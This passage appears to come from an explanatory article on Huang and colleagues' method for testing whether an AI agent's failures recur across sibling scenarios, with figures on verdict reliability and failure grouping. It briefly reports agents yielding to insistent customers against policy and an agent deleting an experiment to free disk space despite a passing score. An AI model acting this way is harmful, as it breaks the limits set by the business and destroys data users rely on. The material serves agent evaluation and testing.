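| Siblings in which the error recurred | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At least two thirds | A behaviour of the agent | 20 |
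| Some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak evidence | 26 |
| None | Specific to the original task | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | Not verified | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations tested on at least three siblings, about half predicted no new errors, and only 21 percent met the standard for describing a behaviour of the agent. A tester who accepted an explanation without testing it might have spent weeks fixing a problem that appears in only one scenario.

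The verdicts are less certain than their names suggest. The search runs each sibling three times and counts the sibling if the error recurs at least once. If an agent makes the error in 20 percent of its runs, there is a 48 percent chance that at least two of three siblings will count and the system will label the error a behaviour of the agent. If the agent makes the error in 5 percent of runs, there is a 63 percent chance that it will not appear in any of the nine runs and the system will label it specific to the original task. An error that rare could still matter to a shop with thousands of customers. An explanation can also fail the test because the siblings left out something important, such as a long conversation before the customer starts to insist.

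Nine more runs cost about $4 at the τ-bench airline price, plus the cost of building and checking the siblings. That is little to spend on a serious failure but a lot to spend on each of several hundred minor ones.

Huang and colleagues then group failures with similar causes and write a description of each group. From 1,244 failures they produced 536 descriptions. One covers eight failures in which the agent transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the remaining required steps. These descriptions are much more specific than ordinary labels. Among 961 of the failures, the single label "incomplete" covered 264 that their method spread over 163 groups. Two people checked the descriptions for 30 failures, accepting 90 percent of the assigned descriptions and correctly rejecting 83 percent of similar but wrong ones. However, the groups contain only about two failures on average, so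 many of the descriptions rest on very little evidence.

A tester can use a description that passes the sibling test to predict failures in scenarios that haven't run yet. If the shop confirms that its agent gives in to insistent customers, it can search its draft scenarios for ones where a customer insists on something the policy forbids, and run those first. The prediction applies only to that agent, so the shop has to repeat the sibling test after updating it.

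Huang and colleagues studied failures to complete tasks, but the same method should work for harmful actions. After the run in which the agent deleted an experiment to free disk space, a tester could simulate scenarios in which storage runs out and the largest folder holds medical records, customer orders or the company's only backups. If the agent deletes the folder in most of them, the tester has found a dangerous habit, even though the original run received a passing score.
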